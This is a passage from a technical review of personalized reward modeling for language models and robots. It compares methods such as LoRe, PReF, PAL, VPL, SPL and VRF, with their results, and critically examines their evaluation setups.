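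| How much users differ | Frozen reward model, unchanged | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most diverse | 76.1 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| Moderately diverse | 77.8 | 87.2 | 93.6 |
| Nearly uniform | 83.7 | 93.1 | 96.1 |

The pooled model was trained on the same 45,000 comparisons as the personalized model, so the change from the first column to the second comes from fitting the dataset, and the change from the second to the third comes from personalization. Among the most diverse users, personalization cut the error rate from 13.6% to 6.7%. The gain was smaller where users were more alike.

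The shared formula behind the simulated users is not the only feature of the test that favours LoRe. In the most diverse group, nearly every user follows just one of PersonalLLM's ten reward models. About a hundred of the 1,000 seen users therefore have nearly the same preferences as any new user, and LoRe only has to use the nine answers to identify which of ten known tastes the new user has. Each comparison also pairs the user's highest-scoring response of eight with the lowest-scoring one, and simulated users always choose the response they score higher, so the problem in the worked example doesn't arise. Bose and colleagues also report gains for real people, on PRISM and Reddit TLDR, though accuracy there is much lower.

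### PReF and its human evaluation

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) present PReF, which uses the same weighted sum but allows negative weights. For a user who dislikes humour, PReF can put a negative weight on a base reward for humour, while LoRe would need another base reward that favours seriousness.

PReF penalizes the squares of the weights to keep them from growing without limit. This penalty is a prior centred on zero, and a user whose weights are all zero has no preference between any two responses. LoRe's weights always add up to one, so even before the user's first answer its model keeps whatever the base rewards have in common, such as a general tendency to score accurate responses higher.

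Joint training is harder than fitting a new user. The weights and the base rewards multiply each other, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged, and training can also settle on poor solutions. PReF therefore starts with a singular value decomposition of the table of users' answers, a standard way to find the closest low-rank table, and then refines the result with the comparison loss. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random values instead, results varied much more between training runs, especially for new users.

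The decomposition needs many users to judge the same pairs of responses, and few public datasets provide this. PRISM's participants held separate conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to simulate them and supply 50 judgements for each pair. They also built a dataset called Attributes, with 84 simulated users who each have two traits, such as preferring concise or formal responses. All 84 judged the same 100 pairs. When GPT-4 labelled the main directions in the learned base rewards, its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which resemble the traits assigned to the simulated users.

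On Attributes, a language model acting as judge preferred PReF's responses to the original model's 83% of the time after ten answers from a new user. On PRISM, PReF reached a win rate of 80.2% with ten answers, compared with 61.9% for following the instructions that each participant had written for a chatbot. The judge was again a language model, this time working from the participants' profiles.

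Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. They kept the base rewards learned from the simulated Attributes users. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF selected the first 15 comparisons and used the answers to fit the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one response was GPT-4o's default and the other was a personalized revision of it. The volunteers didn't know that the session had two parts.

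Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they generated many revisions of the default response, each written to express a random combination of traits, and showed the volunteer the one that best fitted the learned weights. The personalized response won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This result used 15 user answers, although the paper's abstract mentions ten.

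The 67% may overstate the effect of personalization. Revising a response could improve it for anyone, and the study had no control group that saw revisions fitted to somebody else's weights. Some volunteers chose the personalized response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their base rewards covered too few traits to include what the indifferent volunteers cared about.

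### What learned base rewards add

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, developed the same architecture independently of the other two groups. They call the base rewards "reward features", and in one experiment they test whether it matters that these are learned from identified users.

Each simulated user either likes or dislikes each of 13 simple measures of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs, which allows for 8,192 different users. The reward model learned its own base rewards from simulated raters' judgements of about 61,000 pairs of responses, without access to the 13 measures. With 32 base rewards and ten answers from each new user, the model predicted about 70% of choices correctly for 500 users outside the training data.

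Barreto and colleagues then refit the final layer of a pooled model for each user, using the same ten answers. This did no better than leaving the pooled model unchanged. They conclude that features learned without regard to who gave each answer don't capture how people differ.

Another possible explanation is that ten answers were too few to fit the final layer of a language model, which has far more than 32 weights, regardless of what information the layer held. LoRe's results suggest this. Its 4,096 numbers come from a reward model trained without user identities, and they proved useful once LoRe had used the seen users' comparisons to find a few directions that mattered. Under either explanation, data from identified users made the difference by teaching the model which few characteristics to look at in a new user.

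More flexible ways of adapting did worse. Barreto and colleagues tried passing the user's parameters through a small neural network instead of a weighted sum. This worked poorly, probably because ten answers were too few to fit so many parameters. They also put the ten answers in a prompt and asked two 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, to predict the next choice. Neither did better than chance. This may be partly because the simulated users judged responses by features such as the number of adverbs, which few real people do.

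In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues replaced users with existing reward models, each trained on many people's preferences, and held out one at a time as the new user. With 50 answers from the new user, their model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. However, the test covered only the more contested pairs, because they had removed pairs on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority.

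The right number of base rewards depends on how varied users are and how many answers each will give. Each extra base reward can describe users' tastes more finely, but it also adds a weight to estimate for each user. Barreto and colleagues needed at least 32 base rewards to keep accuracy steady as their simulated users became more diverse, although the data were based on only 13 measures. On PRISM, with 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six.

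A weighted sum also makes it easier to generate responses. An engineer can prepare one language model for each base reward in advance and blend them according to the user's weights, without training a new model for every user. A simpler option is to generate several responses and keep the one with the highest reward. Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 candidates. The simulated users preferred responses selected using their adapted reward model to those selected using the pooled model, and did so more often as the number of candidates grew.

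### Ideal points

A single weight on length can only favour longer responses or shorter ones, but many people prefer a length in between. In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a model for such cases, in which each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option lies closer to it. Someone whose ideal is 150 words would choose a 170-word response over one of 40 words or one of 400.

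Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, apply this to language models. They learn *K* prototype points **p**ₖ that all users share, and place each user's ideal point **a**ᵢ at a weighted average of them. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, as in LoRe. A network *f* maps both responses and ideal points into a space where distance should match people's judgements. The user's dislike of a response is the squared distance:

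$$c_i(x, y) = \left\lVert f(x, y) - f(a_i) \right\rVert^2, \qquad a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\, p_k$$

For a new user, the network and the prototypes stay fixed and only that user's weights change. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from the average of the seen users' weights when the new user has not yet answered anything.

In this version, the weights pass through *f* before they affect the reward, so it isn't a low-rank reward model. But if *f* left every point unchanged, expanding the square would turn the model into an ordinary weighted sum, in which each base reward is minus the squared distance to one prototype. A low-rank model can therefore also represent a preference for medium length, as long as the shared network learns base rewards that peak at different lengths.

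A second version of PAL makes the ideal point depend on the prompt and scores responses by how closely directions match instead of by distance. Its reward is a weighted sum of base rewards, and Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of their formula.

PAL has done poorly in other groups' tests. On the most diverse unseen PersonalLLM users, it scored 86.5%, about the same as the pooled model. On Attributes, its responses won 59% of comparisons after ten answers, against 83% for PReF. Both groups were comparing PAL with their own method, although Bose and colleagues ran the original code and Shenfeld and colleagues gave every method the same number of tuning runs. Chen and colleagues report competitive accuracy on a summarization dataset. They add that strict instructions to annotators remove much of the disagreement that a method like theirs is meant to learn.

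### Hand-designed features and recommender systems in robotics

Roboticists used weighted sums of this kind well before language-model researchers did. In Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, a person compares pairs of simulated driving trajectories and the system learns a reward from the answers. The reward in this line of work has the form

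$$R(\xi) = w^\top \varphi(\xi)$$

where ξ is a trajectory and φ(ξ) is a list of features that an engineer has written down. For a car, they might include its speed and its distance from other cars. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) spells out what an answer tells the robot. If the person makes no mistakes, choosing trajectory A over B shows that the weighted difference between their features is positive, which rules out every set of weights that would make it negative.

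Fitting a new user in LoRe is essentially the same calculation, with learned base rewards in place of the engineer's features. The robot version needs no earlier users because the engineer's choice of features serves as the prior. If the engineer leaves out something the person cares about, no choice of weights can make up for it.

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) makes this criticism and proposes learning the features from comparisons as well. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that also estimates its uncertainty at each point. They chose questions so that fewer would be needed.

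The driving experiment shows little about differences between people, although it learned a separate set of weights from each person's answers. According to *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Sadigh and colleagues found that their participants ended up with similar rewards. The weights mostly described good driving, so the experiment was closer to learning a task than individual preferences.

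Recommender systems have recently given robotics a model of personal differences. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, predict how appropriate a particular person would find a robot's action in a particular scene. One person may welcome a robot that serves drinks at a crowded party, while another finds it a nuisance. For person *u*, scene *i* and action *a*, the predicted rating is

$$\hat{y}_{u,i,a} = \sum_k p_{u,k}\, \bar{q}_{i,k}\, r_{a,k} + h_i^\top r_a + b_u + b_i + b$$

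The vectors *p*, *q̄* and *r* describe the person, the scene and the action. For a given scene and action, each product of *q̄* and *r* acts as a base reward, and *p* holds the person's weights. A network computes the vector *h* from the scene's features. This vector supplies a prediction that is the same for everyone, which helps when there is little data about the person. The last three terms are offsets. For example, *b_u* is higher for people who rate everything generously.

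Ozbey and colleagues tested StARS on two datasets of human ratings. In MannersDB+, 444 people rated household actions, such as vacuuming or carrying food, in simulated living rooms. Adding StARS to the best of five scene models raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.31 to 0.57. In SocNav1, 12 people rated how a robot moved around others, and adding StARS to the best scene model raised the correlation from 0.92 to 0.94. The SocNav1 raters agreed enough that a model that ignored who they were already predicted most of the variation in their ratings.

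These results concern personal differences, which is rare in robotics, but they don't show few-shot adaptation to a new person. Ozbey and colleagues split the ratings at random, so the people in the test set were also in the training set, with an average of about 17 ratings each in MannersDB+. Part of the gain is also hard to interpret because the data were ratings rather than comparisons. Knowing that someone rates generously helps predict their next rating, but not which of two actions they would prefer, because generosity adds the same offset to both ratings. Ozbey and colleagues didn't test these offsets alone, so their share of the gain is unknown.

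### What a weighted sum cannot express

In a weighted sum, a high score on one base reward can make up for a low score on another, but some people don't judge that way. Suppose two base rewards measure accuracy and friendliness, and a user insists on a reasonable amount of both. Response A scores (5, 5), B scores (10, 1) and C scores (1, 10), and the user prefers A to both B and C. With weights *w* and 1 − *w*, A always gets 5 points, B gets 1 + 9*w* and C gets 10 − 9*w*. A beats B only if *w* is below 4/9 and beats C only if *w* is above 5/9, so no value of *w* fits both preferences.

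A third base reward equal to the lower of the two scores would solve the problem. A neural network can represent it, because base rewards can be as complicated as the network allows and only the last step has to be a weighted sum. But the network will learn this base reward only if enough users in the training data judged responses this way. A new user's answers can change only the weights on the base rewards already learned.

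The same restriction applies to tastes that depend on the subject. A user may want short answers about cooking and long ones about medicine, but the user's weights are the same for every prompt. A single base reward could capture this pattern if many users in the training data shared it. If people combined subjects and lengths in many different ways, the model would need separate base rewards for each subject, and a new user would have to answer questions about each subject.

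## Inferring a hidden user variable, in robots and in language models

A reward model can also take a description of the user as an extra input, alongside the behaviour or response it scores. This description is a list of numbers, called the latent user variable, that a second network, the encoder, computes from the user's comparisons. The reward network can combine these numbers with a response in any way it learned during training, so the user's reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. To adapt to a new user, the model runs the encoder once on that user's comparisons, without gradient steps.

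Poddar and colleagues call their version variational preference learning (VPL). They tested it on both simulated robots and language models, which is rare for a personalization method.

### How VPL turns answers into a reward

VPL goes from a user's answers to a personal reward in four steps:

1. The encoder reads the chosen and the rejected option of each comparison, in that order, and turns the pair into one vector.
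2. An attention layer, which accepts any number of vectors, combines those from all the user's pairs.
3. The encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over the latent variable *z*, with a mean and a spread for each component. A user whose answers reveal little should get a wide distribution.
4. VPL draws a value of *z* from this distribution and feeds it to the reward network together with a new response, which the network scores.

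In the language version, the encoder and the reward network work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained language model computes for each prompt and response. In the robot version they work on states, such as the positions of the gripper and the object. The Bradley-Terry model stays the same, except that every reward now depends on *z*:

$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A,\,z) - r(B,\,z))}}$$

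Ideally, training would maximise the probability of each user's answers, averaged over all possible values of *z*. Nobody can calculate that average exactly for a neural network. Poddar and colleagues borrow a solution from variational autoencoders, networks that compress data into a few random variables and reconstruct it. They maximise a simpler expression, which never exceeds the logarithm of the true average when β is 1:

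$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_i)} \left[ \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid z) \right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( q(z \mid D_i) \,\|\, p(z) \right)$$

Here *q* is the encoder's distribution for user *i*, given that user's comparisons *D*ᵢ, and *p* is a prior distribution that all users share. The first term rises when the model predicts the user's choices correctly. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior. If the prior is a standard Gaussian, each component of *z* with mean μ and spread σ costs

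$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1.

The penalty stops the encoder from memorising the training users by assigning each one a very precise value of *z* far from the prior. It also matters for robots because their policy trains on values of *z* drawn from the prior, so it will not have learned to serve users whose values lie far outside it. In the robot experiments, Poddar and colleagues also let the prior's mean and spread change during training, and found that this made training more stable.

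Like LoRe, VPL needs answers grouped by person, but no other information about each person. For larger language datasets, Poddar and colleagues repeated each training comparison four or eight times, each time giving the encoder a different sample of the same user's other answers. They report that the encoder didn't learn well without this added variety.

### Putting users' rewards on one scale

A shared policy has to learn from every user's reward, but comparisons don't tightly constrain the scale of those rewards. When a person sometimes gives contrary answers, the frequency of those answers limits how large the gaps between reward scores can be. With a simulated user who never makes a mistake, there is no such limit, so the scale depends on details such as when training stops.

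A policy trained on all these rewards will learn mostly from the users whose rewards are largest, even if their preferences are no stronger than anyone else's.

The probabilities that come out of the Bradley-Terry model always lie between 0 and 1, so Poddar and colleagues use them as the reward. A state's new reward is the average probability that the user prefers it to the states in a comparison set *C*, which held 1,000 states in their experiments:

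$$\tilde{r}(s, z) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{s' \in C} P(s \succ s' \mid z)$$

Suppose the comparison set has only three states, with raw rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for one user and 0, 10 and 20 for another. The second user's range is ten times as wide as the first's. After the conversion, the first user's rewards run from 0.30 to 0.70 and the second's from 0.17 to 0.83, so the second range is only about 1.6 times as wide.

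The conversion loses some information. For the second user, the new reward is close to a ranking, because a better state almost always beats a worse one. A state that is slightly better than all the others therefore scores nearly the same as one that is far better. Also, two users whose rewards share the same numerical range may not care equally about the outcome.

Poddar and colleagues also tried two simpler fixes on the maze task described below. Dividing the rewards for each *z* by their mean failed badly, probably because comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards either. The mean can therefore be close to zero or negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the user's preferences. Dividing by the largest reward in the dataset worked reasonably well, though not as well as using probabilities. On the table-top task, these two methods did about equally well.

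### Simulated robots with simulated owners

Computed answers stood in for people in all four robot tasks.

| Task | What the simulated users disagree about |
|---|---|
| Maze navigation | Which of 2 (or 10) locations the robot should go to |
| Table-top placement | Which of two places on a table a box belongs in |
| Household rearrangement | How to rank five places in the home for a bowl |
| Household tidying | Whether to sort kitchen objects by function or by material |

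In the maze and table-top tasks, the policy takes *z* as an input, just as the reward model does. To train it, Poddar and colleagues drew a value of *z* for each stored trajectory and labelled the steps with the reward for that value. They then used Implicit Q-Learning, an algorithm that learns from stored data alone. For a new user, the encoder infers *z* from a few answers and the trained policy acts on it. VPL therefore does all its policy training in advance, whereas Hejna and Sadigh's method had to train a policy for every new task after adapting the reward.

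The household tasks are simpler because the simulated robot can already move and grasp. It only has to choose the place with the highest predicted reward.

VPL had the highest success rate on all four tasks. In the maze, it did nearly as well as a policy that was given the true goal. The pooled model averaged the users' rewards, and its policy went to a wrong location. In the rearrangement task, most users ranked the desk first, so the pooled model's policy put everyone's bowl there. VPL also did better than the pooled model with ten maze locations and with 100 bowl owners. These owners had different rankings, but the robot only had to find each one's favourite among five places.

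In the tidying task, some objects belong in the same place whether the user sorts by function or by material, so asking about them doesn't reveal how the user sorts. VPL's accuracy therefore rose with the number of questions, and choosing informative questions roughly halved the number it needed.

These experiments include both differences between tasks and differences between people. Maze users differ only in the location they want the robot to reach, and Hejna and Sadigh would have called these different tasks. Sorting by material or by function is closer to a personal habit, since it carries over to objects the user has not mentioned. In both cases, the encoder mostly had to identify which of a few known types the user belonged to.

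### Simulated chatbot users

The first language dataset, Pets, has two simulated users who both like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. The second builds on UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Each type of simulated user cares about one of these qualities and always chooses the response that scores higher on it.

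Poddar and colleagues then removed pairs on which the users agreed. With two user types, one that valued helpfulness and one that valued honesty, they kept only pairs on which the two made opposite choices. With four types, they removed the pairs on which all four agreed, along with each type's own ties. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model predicted correctly.

| Dataset and language model | Pooled model | VPL |
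|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs, GPT-2 | 94.92 | 100 |
| Pets, dogs against cats only, GPT-2 | 63.27 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two types, GPT-2 | 49.84 | 74.75 |
| UltraFeedback, two types, Llama 2 7B | 47.17 | 76.41 |
| UltraFeedback, four types, GPT-2 | 53.48 | 61.49 |

In the two-type dataset, every pair appears with opposite labels from the two users, so the pooled model, like any model that ignores the user, gets about half of them wrong. The filter kept only about 4,000 of the original 64,000 pairs, or one in sixteen. On the rest, the two users agreed or at least one had no preference. A gain of 25 points on the filtered pairs would therefore be a gain of less than two points over the whole collection.

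The filter also makes users easy to identify. If every question divides the two types, one answer is enough to tell them apart, provided the encoder has learned which response is more honest. It had ample opportunity to learn this, because the users' answers came from a fixed set of 100 survey questions for GPT-2 and only 16 for Llama 2. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to give each new user the same kind of survey, and that learning from ordinary conversation would be better.

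In another test, they trained both models on a single type, the one that cares about honesty. VPL reached 77.16% and the pooled model 77.04%, so the encoder doesn't lower accuracy when there is nothing to personalize. The test also roughly shows how accurate a model can be when it already knows what the user wants. VPL's 75% with two types is close to that, which suggests that it usually identified the type correctly. Its 61% with four types is much lower. Some of the other scores may be harder to predict than honesty, but VPL probably also confused the types, since many of the remaining questions don't distinguish between them.

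Random errors in the user's answers reduced accuracy gradually. VPL still beat the pooled model when Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the answers. When they reversed half, the answers carried no information, and VPL did no better than the pooled model.

The UltraFeedback results provide little evidence about the "variational" part of VPL, because Poddar and colleagues set β to zero for those runs, which removes the penalty for moving away from the prior. On Pets they used 0.0001. On the harder language data, VPL was therefore an encoder and a reward network with some random noise between them, and only prediction accuracy shaped *z*.

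### Posterior collapse

Training can end in posterior collapse, where the reward model otherwise works normally but a user's answers no longer affect its scores. Early on, the encoder is untrained, so *z* is little more than noise. The reward network can already predict many choices from the response alone, and the quickest way for it to improve is to reduce the influence of the noise. Once it ignores *z*, a better encoder would no longer improve its predictions, so the encoder gets no training signal from them. Only the penalty still trains the encoder, and it is lowest when every user gets the same distribution as the prior.

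Researchers had long known of this problem in variational autoencoders. In robotics, Yu and colleagues had added a training term to guard against a similar failure. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that VPL has this problem and say they are the first to identify it in preference learning.

In one of their three tests for collapse, they replaced the user's *z* with random noise, which made almost no difference to the predicted probabilities in collapsed models. In another, they counted active units, the components of *z* whose mean varies noticeably between users. Many of the VPL runs on UltraFeedback had no active units.

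In the third test, on Pets with two Llama models, they reversed all of a user's answers and ran the encoder again. The reversed answers represent an imaginary user with the opposite preferences, who should get a different *z*. With the smaller model, the means changed sign but the spreads hardly changed. With the larger one, neither changed, so the encoder gave the same description to a user and to that user's opposite.

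Kim and Kim's results don't fit the simple explanation that the penalty is too strong. With two types of user and the smaller model, 88% of units were active at β = 0.000003. Raising β tenfold lowered this to 14%, as one would expect, but lowering β tenfold reduced it to zero. The penalties are also tiny. If all 1,024 components of *z* had means of 2 or −2 and standard deviations of 0.5, the total penalty at β = 0.000003 would be about 0.007, while the loss from guessing one comparison at random is 0.69. A penalty of this size could hardly outweigh the benefit of a useful *z*, but it can make *z* inactive when the reward network already makes no use of it.

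Kim and Kim themselves give two other causes. Preferences about long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so the encoder learns slowly and unreliably. The reward network also receives the full prompt and response, so it can learn from them before *z* becomes useful.

### Training with an opposite user

Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), uses the imaginary opposite user during training. It adds a loss that pushes the two users' means in opposite directions and keeps their spreads alike:

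$$L_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\right) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\left(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\right)$$

The vector ℓ holds the logarithms of the variances, and η sets their weight. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. An encoder that ignores the answers gives both users the same mean and incurs the full penalty in the first term. The imaginary user doesn't have to resemble any real person, and in the UltraFeedback data would always prefer the less honest or less helpful response.

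The second component replaces the Gaussian with a more flexible distribution by passing *z* through two steps that shift and stretch its entries. Kim and Kim split the encoder's information into a part that reverses when the answers are swapped, which alone controls the shift, and a part that stays the same, which alone controls the stretch. In the third component, *z* rescales and shifts each number in the response's embedding before the reward network scores the response, so that a strong preference can have more effect than an uncertain one.

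The table compares accuracy on the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, with β at 0.000003.

| Dataset | Pooled model | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.74 | 75.33 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two types | 62.59 | 62.66 | 63.71 |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 57.40 | 57.14 | 62.21 |

With four types, VPL collapsed at every value of β that Kim and Kim tried, and its accuracy matched the pooled model's. SPL kept 96% of its units active at the setting in the table and gained about five points. With two types, VPL didn't collapse at this setting (91% of its units were active), but its accuracy was still no better than the pooled model's. Active units show that *z* varies between users, but the variation may be unrelated to their preferences.

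These figures differ from those of Poddar and colleagues, whose pooled model scored about 50% on two types. A pooled model can't reach 62% if the two types make opposite choices on every pair, so Kim and Kim's version of the dataset seems to include many pairs on which the types agree. Personalization can't improve accuracy as much on such a dataset, and the user is harder to identify because some answers are the same for both types. This may explain much of the gap between VPL's 75% in Poddar and colleagues' paper and its 63% in Kim and Kim's.

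Kim and Kim also tested the components separately with four types of user. On the larger model, accuracy stayed at 57.18% with the guidance loss alone, and no units were active. The flexible distribution alone reached 59.10%, and adding the guidance loss raised this to 62.14%. Combining the flexible distribution with the third component instead gave almost the same accuracy, 62.08%. The guidance loss mattered more on the smaller model, where removing it from the full method lowered accuracy by about three points. The best combination therefore depends on the model, though every version that clearly beat the pooled model included the flexible distribution.

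In another test, each user supplied only two to four pairs, fewer than before. SPL's accuracy on the smaller model fell to 58.12%, compared with 56.94% for the pooled model. Preventing collapse keeps the predicted reward dependent on the user, but it can't make up for having so few answers from each one.

### The same failure in a social robot

Roboticists had encountered posterior collapse four years earlier. *Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics* (Ballou, Alameda-Pineda and Reinke, 2022) aimed to make robots adjust quickly to different social settings, such as a care home, where a robot should keep further from people than in an office. The paper built on PEARL, an algorithm that infers a latent variable for each task and gives it to the policy.

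PEARL's encoder takes in what the robot did over 200 time steps and the reward it received at each step. PEARL therefore adapts a policy to a reward that the robot can already observe. It doesn't use human comparisons or learn a reward model. Still, its loss has the same kind of penalty as VPL's, and its latent variable can collapse for similar reasons.

In one simulated task, a robotic head decides where to look. Its reward is a weighted sum of three parts: seeing people, seeing whoever is speaking, and avoiding sudden movements. The weights differ from task to task, and the latent variable had three components to represent them, but two collapsed. Losing one was harmless, because the three weights add up to one and so can be described by two numbers. Losing the other forced the encoder to arrange all the tasks along a single line, with tasks that rewarded seeing people at one end, tasks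 that penalised movement at the other, and tasks that rewarded seeing the speaker in the middle.

Ballou and colleagues left the encoder as it was and made its output easier to use. They passed each component through a row of bell-shaped functions, usually nine, each of which responds most strongly near its own centre *c*:

$$\tilde{z}_{j} = \exp\left(-\delta_{j}\,(z - c_{j})^2\right)$$

To recognise a speaker task from its position on the line, a policy has to learn that *z* lies between two boundaries. With the extra layer, one function can have a high value in the middle of the line, so the policy needs only a single threshold on that value.

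The average return on new gaze tasks rose from 516 to 549. It rose from 460 to 542 when the reward combined the three parts in more complicated ways, and from 297 to 344 in a simulated room where the robot had to reach a target without disturbing five people. The baseline had a similar number of parameters, so the gains don't come from a bigger network.

The extra layer delayed the collapse by about 400,000 training steps, after which the same two components stopped carrying information. Ballou and colleagues also trained new policies on frozen encoders from the two versions and found no significant difference between them. The latent variable was no better than before, so the benefit probably came from the form in which the policy received it. Such a layer can help only while some component still carries information, so it could not have helped when VPL collapsed completely on four types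 of user.

### Combining a latent distribution with base rewards

LoRe's base rewards help when a user has given few answers, and VPL's encoder avoids per-user fitting and can represent uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a method called variational reward factorization (VRF).

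VRF's encoder produces a separate Gaussian for each of the user's comparisons, with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and multiplies them to get one distribution for the user:

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i / \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1 / \sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1 / \sigma_i^2}$$

Comparisons with lower variance count for more in the estimate of the user variable. If one comparison gives a mean of 1 with variance 1, and another gives a mean of 3 with variance 4, the combined estimate has a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.8.

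Each base reward also has a Gaussian of its own in the same space. VRF measures the distance between the user's distribution and that of each base reward, taking both means and spreads into account, and gives nearby base rewards more weight:

$$w_{u,k} = \frac{\exp(-d(q_u, p_k)^2 / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-d(q_u, p_j)^2 / \tau)}$$

The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest base reward. After this step, VRF is an ordinary low-rank reward model. Finding the weights took 0.6 milliseconds per user, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit them by gradient descent. These figures exclude the time the language model needs to read the user's comparisons.

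During training, VRF makes less confident predictions when the base rewards disagree. It calculates the weighted mean *m* and variance *v* of their score differences for a pair of responses, and predicts the user's choice with probability

$$P = \sigma\left( \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}} \right)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose a user gives equal weight to two base rewards, one of which puts the first response three points ahead while the other puts it one point behind. The mean is 1 and the variance 4, so the prediction is 65% instead of 73%. The division never changes which response comes out ahead. It can improve accuracy only by changing what the model learns, since doubtful pairs have less influence on training.

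Lee and colleagues want the user's variance to reflect both inconsistent tastes and a shortage of data, but their formula captures the shortage of data more directly. The formula for σᵤ² doesn't include the means, so two comparisons that point in opposite directions give the same variance as two that agree. Another answer always reduces the variance, even if it contradicts earlier ones. Inconsistent users can get a wide distribution only if the encoder assigns a high variance to their individual comparisons.

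VRF also changes the prior. VPL's penalty pulls all users towards one centre, whereas VRF's prior is a mixture of the base rewards' Gaussians, which a separate loss keeps apart. Different users can therefore have different values of *z*, each close to any one of the Gaussians, without a large penalty. Lee and colleagues didn't count active units, but they found that PRISM's users were spread over all the base rewards, which a fully collapsed encoder could not have produced.

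Their tests started from a small general language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and trained all of it. The table shows accuracy for unseen users.

| Dataset | Pooled model | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 90.5 | 88.6 | 95.1 |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 comparisons per seen user | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| PRISM | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

VRF came first on all three datasets, but on the two with real people it beat the pooled model by only one or two points, and VPL did worse than the pooled model on both. On PersonalLLM, LoRe also did worse than the pooled model, although it had done better in Bose and colleagues' own test. Bose and colleagues used a larger frozen reward model, and their pooled model was much weaker than Lee and colleagues'. The methods' ranking depends partly on the underlying model, and each group found that its own method did best.

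VRF lost most of its advantage when its mixture prior was replaced with a standard Gaussian. Accuracy for unseen users dropped to 91.4% on PersonalLLM and 60.3% on PRISM. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy less, to 93.5% and 60.8%. The standard Gaussian pulls every user towards the same centre, which on these two datasets was worse than having no prior on *z*. This fits with Poddar and colleagues' choice to switch the penalty off for UltraFeedback.

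VRF's probabilities were also better calibrated in most settings. On PRISM, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. On the larger Reddit TLDR split, its calibration was slightly worse than the pooled model's.

Lee and colleagues then used the rewards to choose among eight responses to each prompt, and a language model judge preferred VRF's choices to those of the other methods. That comparison may favour VRF, because the eight responses were written in styles named after VRF's own base rewards and so suited it unusually well.

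### Describing the user in words

Users cannot check or correct a list of 1,024 numbers. Kim and Kim also cite evidence that preferences about text are hard to compress into a single vector. The evidence comes from a 2025 paper by Nam, Wan and colleagues, two of whom had worked on VPL. That paper uses written summaries of the user instead.

*SynthesizeMe* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) has a language model explain a user's past choices and condense the explanations into a persona, a short written description of the user. The persona then goes into the prompt of the model that judges new responses. This gives each user a personal reward model by changing only the prompt, not the weights. A persona can't collapse the way *z* does, because no encoder has to learn it jointly with the reward. The judge may still use the persona poorly, as the language models did when Barreto and colleagues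 gave them a user's answers in a prompt.

The corresponding robot method, *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023), uses a general rule instead of a learned reward. A language model summarises a few examples of where a person puts things into a rule, such as light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. The robot then applies the rule to objects not in the examples. Because the rule names the destination, the robot doesn't need a score to compare alternatives. It picks up each object and puts it away with skills it already has.

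Poddar and colleagues modelled their tidying task on this one, but VPL learns a reward for each possible place. When there are only a few places to choose from, the written rule is simpler and the owner can read it. A reward is more useful when the robot has to learn the movement itself, because the reward can score behaviour that no one has described in words.

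## Whether meta-learning also helps with language-model users

In January 2026, Cai and colleagues introduced Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), a low-rank reward model trained with MAML. MRM is the most direct test of the robot method on language-model users because each seen user takes the place of a robot task. MAML's outer step checks how well the model serves each of these users after adapting to only a few of their answers, a check that LoRe's training doesn't make for its base rewards.

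### MRM's two loops

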